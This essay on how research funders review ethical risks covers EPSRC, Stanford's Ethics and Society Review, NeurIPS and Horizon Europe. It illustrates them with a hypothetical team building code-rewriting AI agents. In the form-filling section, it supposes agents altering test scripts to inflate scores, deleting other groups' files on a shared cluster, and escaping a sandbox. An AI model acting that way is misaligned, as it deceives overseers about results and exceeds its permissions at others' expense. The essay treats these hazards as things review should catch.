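Scoring is still useful for hazards with accident records, such as chemical spills or equipment failures, because it helps a safety officer decide what to look at first. For capability research, a funder would do better to keep the likelihood and severity ratings separate, require evidence for each, and have someone read every entry that has the highest severity rating or describes an irreversible harm, however unlikely the applicants think the harm is.

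### EPSRC's experiment with a risk register

In 2009 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), Britain's largest public funder of basic innovation research, tried a risk register in a funding call. EPSRC wanted nanoscience projects that could capture or use carbon dioxide, and particularly encouraged work on capturing it from the open air. Nanowerk's *EPSRC third Nanotechnology Grand Challenge opens in June* (2009) described a budget of up to £5 million and two stages, outline proposals and then full ones.

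Richard Owen, a researcher helping to design the call, added the register. The University of Exeter's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study written to promote his work, describes this as the first time EPSRC had formally asked applicants to consider the wider impacts of their research. Applicants had to identify environmental, societal and other impacts and any ethical concerns, assess the risks qualitatively, and say who would manage them. They also had to assess how uncertain each risk was, which many registers do not include. According to a workshop summary by EPSRC (2010), peer reviewers read the registers and the funding panel used them as a secondary criterion. Another research council offered to pay for good social science within the projects.

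Owen and Goldberg (2010) found in *Responsible Innovation* that applicants had completed the registers conservatively. Most of the impacts they listed concerned researchers' health while making and handling nanoparticles or building prototype devices. They identified few wider environmental impacts and no future impacts on society. Yet the call combined nanotechnology with geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), and expert bodies had reported large uncertainties about the wider effects of both. An applicant could have asked, for instance, whether the promise of cheap carbon capture would make governments less willing to cut emissions.

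Some teams did much better, proposing ways to find effects they could not yet name. They brought in investigators from outside engineering and nanoscience, and proposed to assess a product's environmental effects from manufacture to disposal, or to look for social consequences during the research. Some also planned to consult the public.

Owen interviewed applicants who had listed only minor risks. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that these applicants said they had no guidance on which impact assessment methods to use, or how to use them, and felt "out of their depth". This is believable, since chemists regularly fill in laboratory safety forms but seldom have to forecast social change. But applicants competing for money also had a reason to leave out hazards they could not control, and they were unlikely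 to admit this in an interview. Owen and Goldberg point to the unpredictability of innovation.

The study covers one call in one field and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much each explanation contributed. The better registers do not prove that hiring a social scientist helps, because teams that already cared about wider impacts were probably more likely to hire one. The omissions are still informative, because applicants left out societal entries even though the form explicitly included impacts on society and they knew reviewers would read it.

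In April 2010 EPSRC discussed the results with researchers, funders and companies at the University of Westminster. The delegates liked the general approach but agreed that it should apply to whole research programmes rather than single projects. They also wanted more training and more consistent peer review. One idea was to start the technical projects and add a shared project six months later, in which some of the same researchers would work with people from other disciplines on risks, benefits and public engagement.

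For the code-rewriting agents, a funder would need risk assessments of both the whole programme and each project. The effect of faster model training is better assessed at programme level, because it depends on everything else that AI developers are doing, and each of 20 small teams could truthfully answer that its own contribution was negligible. But only the individual team can say what permissions its agents will have on the cluster.

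### AREA, the framework EPSRC uses now

EPSRC funded further work rather than turning the register into a standard form. In that work, Stilgoe, Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed four dimensions of responsible innovation: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. In 2013 EPSRC adopted a policy based on these dimensions, which it renamed anticipate, reflect, engage and act (AREA).

In the version EPSRC updated in January 2026, researchers anticipate by describing the impacts that might arise, "intended or otherwise", without trying to predict which will happen. They reflect on the work's purposes and uncertainties and on their own assumptions. They then engage by opening these questions to other people, and act by changing the direction of the research in response.

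The code-rewriting team could first consider who would gain from cheaper training and what might follow if agents took over more of AI research. It might then ask why it wants to automate this task and not another, and talk to safety researchers and the people who run the cluster. If those conversations raised serious doubts, the team could limit its agents to finding errors in training code. The team would probably not reach that idea by filling in a risk register, because people who fill one in tend to take the project as given and look for safeguards.

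AREA also avoids the invented probabilities, but it leaves reviewers very little to check. EPSRC does not wish to be prescriptive and allows that detailed consideration may sometimes be premature or unwarranted. For other research, it may highly recommend the approach or even require it. It generally recommends that all researchers show awareness of the principles and commitment to them, and it expects them to report concerns to EPSRC and their own institutions as these emerge. A team could meet AREA with anything from a paragraph to a year of public meetings. Judged by Sandin's four questions for a precautionary rule, AREA specifies no particular threat or level of evidence, and its force varies from call to call.

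Owen, Pansera and colleagues (2020), in *Organisational institutionalisation of responsible innovation*, followed responsible innovation at EPSRC and the universities it funds from 2008 to 2018. They found that it had become well established within EPSRC before 2013, but university researchers had taken it up only to a limited extent. It conflicted with how they were used to working and with existing ideas of what scientists are responsible for. Two of the paper's authors had helped develop the framework, so they had no obvious reason to understate its success. Their data end before the recent growth in AI research, and uptake may have changed since.

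### Statements written for AI research

Some forms designed for AI have the opposite weakness, because they name particular problems and leave out others. In *Ethical funding for trustworthy AI*, Gardner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proposed that funders require a "Trustworthy AI Statement" in every application. Applicants would justify using AI at all, then cover data quality, privacy, tests for bias, explainability (whether people can understand why a system produced a result), the diversity of those involved, governance, and the technology's long-term consequences. They would have to write about the specific project rather than restate their university's policy.

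The model for the AI statement was a Gender Equality Statement that two large British funds for international research already required. Applicants had 3,500 characters, and the funds could reject them if the project would harm gender equality or if they had given the subject too little thought. The sample wording for AI is weaker because it lets the funder reject a proposal only if the statement is missing or if the funder expects the project to produce unfair outcomes for different groups. A fair system with a thin statement would therefore pass, as would a system that could attack other computers, even if the statement fully disclosed this.

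Gardner and colleagues argue that small procedural changes can have large effects, and cite orchestras where, by their account, women's share of places rose from 5% to 35% after auditions were held behind a screen. The comparison is not very close, because the screen removed information that had biased the judges, and worked whatever they believed, while a statement adds information written by the person with the most to gain from a favourable reading. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the statement could become "ethics-washing", but reply that even a poor one leaves a record that someone can audit later. They report no trial, and suggest that the first funder to adopt the statement compare the projects it funded before and afterwards.

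They also want all the ethical material in one section so that reviewers can find it easily. UKRI did the opposite when it dropped its separate "Pathways to Impact" section, because it wanted applicants to build impact into the main proposal. Hazards are easier to check in one section, but reviewers should compare that section with the main proposal, where the team describes what it will build. A precaution that appears only in the ethics section may have no budget or staff.

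Neither the Gender Equality Statement nor the Trustworthy AI Statement covers research that would be dangerous if it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika addressed part of this problem in 2022 with a risk sheet on which researchers consider whether their safety work also advances capabilities. The code-rewriting team might present its project as safety research, since agents that edit training code could also find dangerous errors in it. Reviewers could then ask the team to measure, in the pilot, how much the agents speed up training and how many planted errors they find. If training gets 30% faster and the agents miss most of the errors, it is hard to justify calling the project safety research.

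### What happened when NeurIPS made statements compulsory

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, introduced the field's best-known compulsory statement. It required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible societal consequences, "both positive and negative". If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the discussion did not apply. Reviewers checked whether authors had addressed the subject adequately, but the conference did not reject papers solely because of the statement.

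Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets. Specialist reviewers can evidently change what researchers publish, but these figures don't measure how much the impact statements contributed, because a reviewer could have objected to a dataset without reading the impact section.

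There is less evidence about the statements themselves. Prunkl and colleagues mention that several reviewers complained on social media about the statements' quality, which shows that some were bad but not how many. Scientists and scholars have made similar complaints about the US National Science Foundation, which uses "broader impacts" as one of its two criteria for judging grant applications. Funders' instructions tend to emphasise benefits to society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

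Prunkl and colleagues also warn that a compulsory statement could do harm. It could suggest that an engineer can anticipate a method's social consequences in a few paragraphs, when a social scientist would need a long study. And if authors understate the risks, both they and their readers may feel safer than they should. But AI researchers know better than most people what their methods can do and where they fail, and early warnings give policymakers more time. Both arguments are plausible, and they are consistent with having authors describe technical failures on the form and leaving the social forecasting to someone else.

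A conference statement comes too late for prior review anyway. By the time the code-rewriting team submitted a paper, its agents would have completed their 2,000 runs. The four requirements would affect the team at different times and with different force:

| Requirement | When the team would write | Question most relevant to the agents | Possible consequence of a poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC's 2009 register | With the application | Impacts on society, with their risk and uncertainty | A lower mark on a secondary criterion |
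| AREA | Before and during the work | Impacts that might arise, intended or not | None fixed in advance; depends on the call |
| Trustworthy AI Statement | With the application | Long-term consequences of the technology | Rejection, but only for unfair outcomes or a missing statement |
| NeurIPS in 2020 | After the work | Positive and negative societal consequences | A request to revise the section |

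Even when applicants answer a form well, reviewers need an agreed standard for judging the answers. In 2015 researchers submitted a study of internet censorship to SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference. They had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world to test which websites were accessible, without those people's knowledge or consent. After long debate, the programme committee published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy. The committee knew what the researchers had done, so a more detailed form would not have settled whether it was acceptable.

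### A form for the code-rewriting agents

The invented team now has to fill in its register. For the hazard field, a weak answer would be "The agents may behave in unexpected ways." A strong one would describe separate chains of events:

> 1. An agent raises its score by altering the test script instead of improving the training code, and we publish a false result.
> 2. An agent runs short of storage and deletes other groups' files on the shared cluster.
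> 3. The method works, we publish it, and developers with weaker safeguards than ours use it to train more capable models sooner.

The first two are failures of the experiment, and a careful engineer would probably think of them. The third would result from the experiment's success, and EPSRC's nanoscience applicants left out entries of that kind. An American IRB would have to ignore it even if the project were subject to IRB rules.

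For likelihood, the weak answer is "Low (2 out of 5)". The strong answer depends on a pilot:

> In 40 runs on an isolated machine, agents altered the test script three times and never deleted a file outside their own folder. At that rate we expect about 150 altered tests in 2,000 runs. With only 40 runs, we cannot rule out such deletions in up to about 7% of runs. We have no data on how quickly other developers would adopt the method, so we give no figure for hazard 3.

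Reviewers can check this against the pilot's logs, and they learn that the first hazard is practically certain to occur unless the team prevents it. But the answer also makes the team look more dangerous than a rival that wrote "2". A funder that wants such answers has to tell its reviewers to credit them, and it may have to pay for the pilot. For the third hazard, leaving the estimate blank is better than inventing a percentage, and the panel can still consider how severe and reversible the harm would be.

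For remaining risk, a weak answer would be "Negligible, because the agents run in a sandbox", meaning a restricted computing environment. A strong answer would explain what the restrictions leave open:

> Agents will not have permission to edit test scripts or write outside their own storage. The cluster manager, who can stop any run, will check both restrictions before we start. An agent could still find a flaw in the restrictions, or exploit a weakness in a test script without editing it, so we will retest every reported improvement on data the agents have never used. None of this reduces hazard 3. We will hold back the code until an outside expert has reviewed it, but we cannot withdraw it once we publish it.

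The funder could copy most of these commitments into the grant agreement and make the cluster manager's test a condition for releasing money. The outside expert's review is a limited safeguard because the team has not promised to follow the advice. A paper that describes the method well may also be enough for others to rebuild it without the code. If the panel considers the third hazard serious, it has to decide before making the award whether it wants the agents to succeed.

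## Stanford's review before grant money is released

Since 2020, Stanford University has required some AI researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work before they receive a grant. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) grew out of a rejected application. In an email about that application, Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean, remarked that IRBs look at risks to human subjects and ignore risks to human society. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls turning her remark into a plan for a review that researchers must complete before grant money is released. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds research across the university, began a trial of the review in spring 2020.

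### From the statement to the money

Applicants attach a statement of about one page to their proposal. HAI judges scientific merit first and sends the ESR only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel read each one, usually one from the applicants' broad field and one with a different perspective. In the first year, the panel's members came from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, anthropology and philosophy.

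Each reader writes comments and rates their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants see only the comments. The rating helps the panel's chairs choose which projects the whole panel should discuss. The panel then clears some projects and asks the other applicants to reply. These applicants may have to promise particular precautions, and some go through several rounds or meet the chairs. Bernstein and colleagues kept the first comments anonymous and had the chairs handle the later correspondence because panellists were criticising their own colleagues. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* puts the whole exchange at one to two weeks.

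Finally, the panel sends HAI its recommendation. HAI releases the money only after receiving it, so the panel can delay a grant. As a last resort, the panel may recommend against funding, but it cannot refuse a grant because HAI insisted on keeping the final decision. If the panel and the applicants cannot agree, HAI's executive leadership decides.

### What the statement asks for

The first form, Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020*, dates from when the scheme was still called the Ethics Review Board. In the first part, applicants described the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that researchers in their field should follow and explained how their own design applied them. Bernstein and colleagues had added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

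The later instructions, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, draw on more than 70 reviewed proposals. They suggest three entries for each risk: a description, a principle and a commitment. The team with the code-rewriting agents might write:

> The risk is that once we publish the method, developers with weaker safeguards could use it to train more capable models sooner. Our principle is that researchers who automate AI development should measure how much a method speeds it up before they release the code. We commit to measuring the speed-up in our pilot and showing the result to two outside experts before deciding whether to publish the code.

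A reviewer can check whether the team keeps that commitment. Applicants also don't have to invent probabilities, as they would for a risk register, but the format has no entry for the risk that remains after the precaution.

The instructions now give sample answers for four common risks: unrepresentative data, design without input from the people affected, dual use, and harm to particular groups. Applicants are also told to leave out anything an IRB would review. In the first year, 14 of 35 statements from small-grant applicants had discussed IRB matters. David Magnus, a bioethicist who co-chairs the panel, recalls in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview that one team building wearable robots had carefully covered the risks to its study participants but had not considered the privacy problems that might follow once people wore the robots in daily life.

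The instructions may have overcorrected. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) assigns risks that arise during the research to the IRB and risks that arise after it to the ESR. Suppose an agent escapes from a laboratory's network during training and damages a stranger's computer. The harm is outside the IRB's remit because the stranger is not a participant in the study, and outside the ESR's because it happens during the research. A panellist could still ask about it, but an applicant who follows the instructions has no reason to bring it up.

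### What the first-year study found

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. All six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%) went through at least one further round of review. The panel eventually supported all 41.

Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the scheme, then surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received answers from 23 projects (66%). Researchers from outside the scheme also interviewed people from 15 projects (43%). The survey left out the large grants, all of which the panel had questioned further.

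Of those who answered, 58% said the ESR had influenced the design of their project, and all said they would use it again. Stanford University gives 95% confidence intervals of 37–77% for the first figure and 87–100% for the second. These intervals are consistent with about 26 responses, so the 58% would be about 15 people.

The intervals account for the small sample but not for the 12 projects that did not reply. If the ESR influenced 13 of the 23 that replied, the share among all 35 could be anywhere from 37% to 71%, depending on how the other 12 would have answered. Willingness was unanimous, but among researchers whose projects passed without a further round, 37% would go through the ESR again only if a funder required it.

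These answers are fairly good evidence that researchers find the process tolerable. Bernstein had expected complaints about red tape, and the survey gave people a chance to make them. The answers are weak evidence that the projects became safer. A researcher who reports an "influence" may have changed anything from a single sentence to the research question, and might have made the change without the review. The study had no comparison group and no record of what participants thought beforehand. A few said they had applied to HAI partly because of the ESR, so the sample probably contained more enthusiasts for the review than an ordinary group of applicants would.

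Of the 16 people interviewed, four (25%) could name something they had changed, well under the 58% in the survey. Two of the changes the interviewees named were large. One engineering team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six other interviewees were at an early stage and expected the ESR to affect their work later. Five reported no change, and one had already collected the data that the panel asked about.

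The panel's written comments are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. Applicants filling in a form alone evidently miss things that other people notice, as EPSRC's nanoscience applicants did. But the count doesn't show how many of the new risks were important, and panellists offered a specific remedy in only six projects. Several researchers complained that the comments didn't indicate how serious each problem was, and one engineer found the last round "a little bit like busy work".

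HAI could test the panel's effect by requiring a statement from every applicant but sending the panel only a random half of the proposals selected for funding. Outside experts could then compare the final research plans without knowing which ones the panel had reviewed. With 35 projects a year, the test would take several years to detect anything but a large difference.

### How the panel handled three projects

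One seed project proposed a non-invasive way to measure people's stress at work. The applicants recognised that employers or governments could use this for surveillance, but offered only to take privacy seriously. Bernstein and colleagues report that the panel asked for specific design features. The team explained how it would protect its own data but did not address what might happen after someone commercialised the technology. After more discussion, the team promised to explain the privacy features and their importance in every paper. The panel accepted this as proportionate to the risk, although employers who want to monitor staff could ignore the explanation.

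Another team was developing models to interpret satellite and similar data for environmental purposes. The team argued that the project added little danger because authoritarian states already had the resources to collect the data such models need. The panellists replied that this was an assumption and that merely naming a possible misuse "does not carry teeth", but they approved the project without asking the team to respond. The exchange improved the written argument but left the question of misuse unresolved.

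The third case comes closest to the hazards that worry people about capability research. Stanford HAI's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), a letter from the ESR's organisers to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), describes a proposal for an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. Chemists could use it to discard dangerous compounds early, but someone who wanted a poison could use the same predictions to find the most promising candidates.

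The applicants noticed this themselves while working through the examples in the ESR's instructions. They promised to tell users what the tool was for and to monitor its use. The panel thought a tool so attractive to malicious users needed more safeguards. The applicants consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the ESR for help. The ESR then began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

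A one-page form with good examples had brought out a serious hazard before the work began, as prior review is meant to do. But nobody knew what precaution would be enough, and a strong precautionary clause would have withheld the money until someone knew. The letter presents the case as a success and doesn't report any delay to the grant or restriction on releasing the model.

### The risks that come up most often

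By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals and worked with more than 250 researchers, whose projects accounted for over $67 million. Its staff record which risks come up in each review. Stanford HAI gives these shares of projects:

| Risk | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening inequality | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the tool or model | 34% |
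| Leaving out affected communities | 26% |
| Mistakes by users | 23% |

None of these categories is specifically for systems that act against their operators' wishes, attack computers without instructions, or speed up the development of more capable AI. Some such cases could be counted under "misuse" or "errors". A funder can't use the table to estimate how common these hazards are, because the percentages depend on which projects HAI funds and what the reviewers look for.

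Most of the projects are probably small applied studies. One recent seed project will predict surges of childhood pneumonia in Ethiopia, and another will test whether more advanced language models get better at simulating people's opinions, according to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026). Bias is a sensible first concern in both. The table also gives a small study the same weight as a large one that might build something much more powerful.

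The instructions probably influence the results too. Applicants read a list of four common risks, which the ESR compiled from earlier reviews, before writing the statements used in the next count. A risk that was rare in 2020 was never added to the list, so later applicants got no reminder to consider it.

The ESR's organisers also prefer to examine a technology in the setting where people will use it. This works well for a tool that diagnoses cancer, because reviewers can ask whether insurers might use its results to deny claims. It works less well for the code-rewriting agents, which could affect every kind of model that anyone trains with code the agents have rewritten. Applicants for that project could describe the effects on one hospital or school in detail and miss the main effect, which is on all those models.

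The letter warns that its list of issues will go out of date as AI research progresses. A funder could adapt the form to capability research by asking what the system could do outside its test environment and how much the project would help other developers build more capable systems. The funder would then need reviewers who could judge the answers.

### Reviewers' time and knowledge

In the first-year study, 15 panellists reviewed 41 proposals. Each proposal had two readers, so each panellist read five or six on average. With 400 proposals, each panellist would have about 53 to read. Magnus told the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that scaling up was the biggest challenge. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that staff or junior researchers could sort the proposals first, so that faculty would have to review only about half.

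Reviewing merit first saves the panel a lot of work. In the seed round that Stanford HAI announced in April 2026, 272 teams applied and 29 received grants. It doesn't save applicants any work, because they must all write a statement. One first-year engineer described a team setting aside two hours to think up bad uses of its technology. If all 272 teams had done the same, the 243 unsuccessful ones would have spent 486 hours on it, mostly for statements that the panel never read. The ESR's organisers could reply that the thinking is useful even if nobody reads the statement.

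It is harder to give a review panel the knowledge it needs. The interests that Bernstein and colleagues list for their first panel range from medical ethics and gender to robotics, with no mention of computer security or biological weapons. Such a panel is well equipped to ask who is missing from a dataset, but it would have more trouble judging whether a restricted computing environment will contain an agent that is good at finding software flaws.

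Reviewers tend to defer to applicants who know more than they do. Panellists once asked an earth scientist how the team would share its findings on sea level with indigenous communities living near the ice. The scientist replied that sea level did not change more for communities near an ice sheet than for anyone else, and the panel dropped the question. The panel was right to do so, and the scientist appreciated the respect. But a team that says its agent cannot escape may be wrong, and its members may be the only people in the discussion who understand the agent. In their letter to NSF, the organisers suggest recruiting extra reviewers for proposals with unusual needs. For capability research, these would be experts with no stake in the project who could test such a claim.

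### Whether coaching counts as precaution

The ESR describes itself as a coach for researchers rather than a reviewer. Margaret Levi, a political scientist and co-chair, went further, saying in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) that decisions are "ultimately up to the individual researcher".

Judged by Sandin's four questions, the scheme is precautionary in its procedure but leaves the substance open. Applicants must take part, and they cannot dismiss a risk merely because it is unproven. But there are no rules on which threats count, how much evidence is enough or what protection must follow. Under the ESR, the money is held until the panel and the applicants have finished their discussion, whereas under the clause for the security-flaw agent in the first section, it is held until the results of a test are in.

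The panel's approval of all 41 proposals is weak evidence of whether it was too lenient. If one proposal in 100 deserved refusal, even a perfect panel would approve every proposal in a group of 41 about two-thirds of the time. Because the panel refused none, the first year's results don't show what HAI would do if the panel advised against a project HAI wanted to fund.

A good argument for coaching is that applicants will be franker with someone who is trying to help than with someone who can take away their grant. However, HAI's seed-grant calls have listed the ESR's recommendation among the selection criteria since at least 2024 (Stanford HAI, *2024 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*). Applicants who read the criteria may reasonably conclude that frankness could hurt their chances of getting a grant.

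In the survey by Bernstein and colleagues, no researcher disagreed more than slightly with giving the ESR power to reject an especially problematic proposal. Eleven interviewees agreed to some degree, and five of them strongly urged the ESR to put rounds of comment ahead of enforcement. Engineers were more hesitant. One feared that funding would come to depend on a combined score for scientific merit and social good, and another thought a worrying outcome was a reason to study a subject further. A medical researcher questioned how much authority the panel should have if it would face no consequences when a project it approved did harm.

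Coaching seems proportionate for most of the projects in the ESR's records. A biased teaching tool can be corrected, and its builders usually want it to work for everyone. The case for a veto is stronger when a mistake would be irreversible and the applicants have no adequate precaution, as with the toxicity predictor. A funder could keep coaching for ordinary projects and let the panel withhold money in those few cases.

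A veto would still apply only to projects that HAI funds. As Levi acknowledges, the ESR depends on a funder willing to withhold money. Bernstein and colleagues answer concerns about academic freedom by noting that researchers can take their projects to other funders. This is a fair defence of the scheme, but getting money elsewhere, such as from a company, is also the easiest way to avoid the panel's review.

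### The scheme in 2026

The ESR is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and requires a one-page ESR statement in each proposal. Applications closed on 18 August, and HAI expects to notify the winners in November. Winners must submit a final report on their findings, impact, plans and publications, but the call doesn't require them to state whether they kept their promises to the panel.

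The scheme has also spread within Stanford. The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, reported that researchers had requested ESR reviews on their own initiative, that ESR staff had begun extending the scheme to other areas of engineering and technology, and that students in an AI design course had done a mock review. The founders hoped from the start that other universities would copy it, and James Landay of HAI predicted in 2021 that some version of it would become the norm in AI development. In a 2024 letter urging NSF to ask applicants about harm to society, the organisers named no other university with such a scheme, though the letter would have been a natural place to mention one.

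## Government review systems in the EU, the United States and China

Governments can make review harder to avoid than a single Stanford institute can. The European Union attaches an ethics review to its research grants. The US Congress has told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to have its applicants address possible harm to society. China requires review of AI research that may pose ethical risks, whoever funds the research.

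### A proposal's path through Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe's "ethics appraisal" starts with the application and can continue until the project ends. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), written for the university's own researchers, describes the steps.

The team first fills in the ethics issues table, a set of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as human participants, personal data, animals and AI. The team also lists the page of the proposal where reviewers can find the details. *Artificial Intelligence in Horizon Europe proposals*, an advice page from the European Society of Endocrinology, quotes the AI question: "Does this activity involve the development, deployment and/or use of Artificial Intelligence?" The team must answer yes, as must a biologist who uses commercial AI software to count cells. As more scientists use AI, reviewers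 learn less from a "yes" about how risky a project is.

Applicants who answer "yes" to any question in the table must write a two-part self-assessment. One part describes the ethical aspects of the project's aims, methods and likely impact, and the other explains how the applicants will comply with ethical principles and the law. Each part is limited to 5,000 characters, but applicants can add an annex.

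Scientific evaluators then judge the proposal's merit. They don't need to comment on ethics, according to the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Proposal Evaluation* (2025), a briefing for evaluators, because successful proposals go on to an ethics review. That review begins with a screening, which the Commission carries out with independent ethics experts during or shortly after the scientific evaluation. The screeners read the whole proposal, including the researchers' CVs, so they can notice a hazard even if the applicants ticked "no", which is an advantage over relying on the declaration alone.

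The screening has three possible outcomes:

- clearance;
- conditional clearance, for instance with an obligation to appoint an independent ethics adviser;
- a full ethics assessment, which must take place before anyone signs the grant agreement.

The third outcome, assessment, is for "serious or complex" issues. Ljubljana's examples include AI applications in which people and machines cooperate, and research that others could misuse. Proposals that involve human embryos or embryonic stem cells go to assessment automatically, but AI projects do so only if the screeners consider their issues serious enough.

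If they do, the team has to supply more information or documents. The assessors may clear the project, clear it subject to requirements in the grant agreement, or ask for more information or a second assessment. They may refuse clearance after the second assessment, and the EU then cannot finance the project. Stanford's panel could only advise against a grant. The Ljubljana guide gives no figures for refusals, so it is hard to tell how strictly the assessors use this power.

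The grant agreement includes conditions from the assessment as deliverables, which the team must submit to the Commission just as it submits research reports. The self-assessment also becomes part of the agreement, according to the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021). If the team wrote that its agents would have no permission to edit test scripts, the Commission could hold it to that commitment. Applicants therefore have a reason to promise only what they can deliver, which may make honest forms more modest and more reliable.

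Once the project is running, the team must report any substantial new ethics issue. The Commission's staff can check the project themselves or have a panel of independent experts review it in depth, sometimes with a site visit. A substantial breach of ethics principles, research integrity or the law can lead to an audit. If the Commission finds that the team has not complied, it may amend the grant agreement. In severe cases, it may reduce the grant or terminate it, after which the team could continue only with other funding.

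### What the Commission asks about AI

The Commission's guide to the self-assessment dates from July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, but it is still in use. Ljubljana referred its researchers to it in April 2026, and the Commission, in the standard wording of its ethics reports, tells grant holders to follow it.

In the guide the single AI question becomes a checklist. Applicants who develop or use AI must explain how they will inform people that they are dealing with an AI system, and of its limits and risks. They must also describe how they will avoid bias and protect fundamental rights, and set out the potential ethics risks with measures against them. Where relevant, they need a detailed risk assessment that covers development, deployment and the period afterwards. Horizon Europe applicants then answer four further questions:

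- whether the system could stigmatise people or discriminate against them;
- whether it interacts with, replaces or influences human decision-making;
- whether it could harm society or the environment, "either through intended applications or plausible alternative uses";
- whether it raises any other ethical issue, such as covert or deceptive AI.

The question about harm to society comes closest to a review of societal risk. It covers misuse as well as intended use, and applicants who answer yes must justify the need for the technology and describe safeguards. In serious or complex cases, they must also prepare an algorithmic or human-rights impact assessment. The code-rewriting team would have to explain why anyone should automate this part of AI research, which is harder than explaining how to protect the university's disks.

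The Commission's examples of social harm are mass surveillance and damage to democracy, the media, the labour market, educational choices and freedoms. The question is broad enough to cover an agent that breaks out of its test environment, or a method that helps developers build more capable AI sooner, but none of the examples concerns either. The Stanford forms suggest that applicants tend to write about the examples they see, so these would lead the team to write about jobs and elections.

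Some of the guide's wording is far too strict for a funder to apply. The European Commission writes that applicants must evaluate an AI system's impact carefully and that "any possible risk of harm must be avoided". Taken literally, this would rule out almost every project, and it conflicts with the Commission's 2000 communication, which rejected pursuing zero risk. It also conflicts with the checklist, which covers mitigating risks and so assumes that some cannot be avoided. Screeners presumably read the wording as requiring reasonable care, but applicants cannot know how much care that is.

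The guide is more useful where it names designs that may be "inherently problematic", including systems that risk deceiving or manipulating people, causing physical or financial harm, or significantly damaging social institutions. The hypothetical project to build a highly persuasive chatbot would probably fall into this group, and screeners could object to it without predicting a particular election campaign. The guide makes some embryo research ineligible for funding, but it does not exclude these projects.

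Applicants who can't yet identify an AI project's risks must describe how they intend to detect, assess and address them, or explain why they don't need a procedure for doing so. A team can therefore apply honestly even if it doesn't know what its agents will do.

### Misuse, and where the guide invokes precaution

The European Commission has applicants report potential misuse in two tables. Projects that could contribute to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that criminals or terrorists could exploit, belong in the security issues table. According to the Commission's *Potential misuse of research* (2021), misuse without a security dimension belongs in the ethics table, under a heading such as personal data or AI. The agent that finds security flaws would belong in the security issues table because criminals could use it to break into computer systems. The persuasive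 chatbot would belong mainly in the ethics table.

To identify possible misuse, applicants consider whether their methods or results could do harm if modified or enhanced, and whether they could serve other, unethical purposes. These questions narrow the discussion when the proposal is for a surveillance camera, but the answer to both is yes for most general-purpose AI research. There, the questions are more useful for starting a discussion than for separating risky proposals from the rest.

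Applicants who identify a concern must provide a risk assessment and explain how they will prevent misuse. The Commission suggests safety training, dummy data, an independent adviser or limits on publication. Only limits on publication would do much about the code-rewriting team's third hazard, that other developers adopt its method. Such limits would also reduce the project's scientific value, and the guide doesn't explain how to decide when that loss is justified.

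Despite this attention to risk, the Commission mentions the precautionary principle only in its section on environment, health and safety, not in those on AI and misuse. The version it states is strong. When there is "plausible scientific evidence for serious risks", applicants must prove that a new technology will not harm the environment. The clause covers all four of Sandin's questions: the threat is serious environmental harm, the evidence must be plausible and scientific, the action is to prove harmlessness, and the duty is mandatory. It goes further than the Commission's 2000 communication, in which the Commission refused to make reversing the burden of proof a general rule.

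An AI project could come under this clause if, for example, an agent was to control a water-treatment plant. The team could then have to prove that its technology would not harm a wetland. Applicants do not have to provide such proof for dangers to people or elections. If the danger is to people, they describe their health and safety procedures instead.

Under the environmental clause, the applicant loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The AI section leaves that decision to the assessors, so it is still a precautionary clause but a weaker one.

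### The 2025 change to robustness

Until 2025, scientific evaluators also helped judge the safety of AI in research proposals. They assessed the AI's "technical robustness" as part of their score for scientific excellence. The European Commission defines technical robustness as resilience to attack, a fallback plan, general safety, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.

Since the 2025 work programme, applicants no longer have to demonstrate AI robustness, and evaluators no longer assess it, unless a topic's conditions require it. An information sheet from the Medical University of Innsbruck reports that the evaluation forms dropped their references to AI robustness and to the environmental principle "do no significant harm". The Commission presents the change as a simplification.

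This approach is sensible for many projects. An astronomer who uses AI to classify galaxies gains little from writing a paragraph on resilience to attack. But for an AI agent that finds security flaws, resilience to attack and a fallback plan are among the things a safety reviewer most needs to know about. The scientific evaluators are also the people most likely to have the technical knowledge to judge them.

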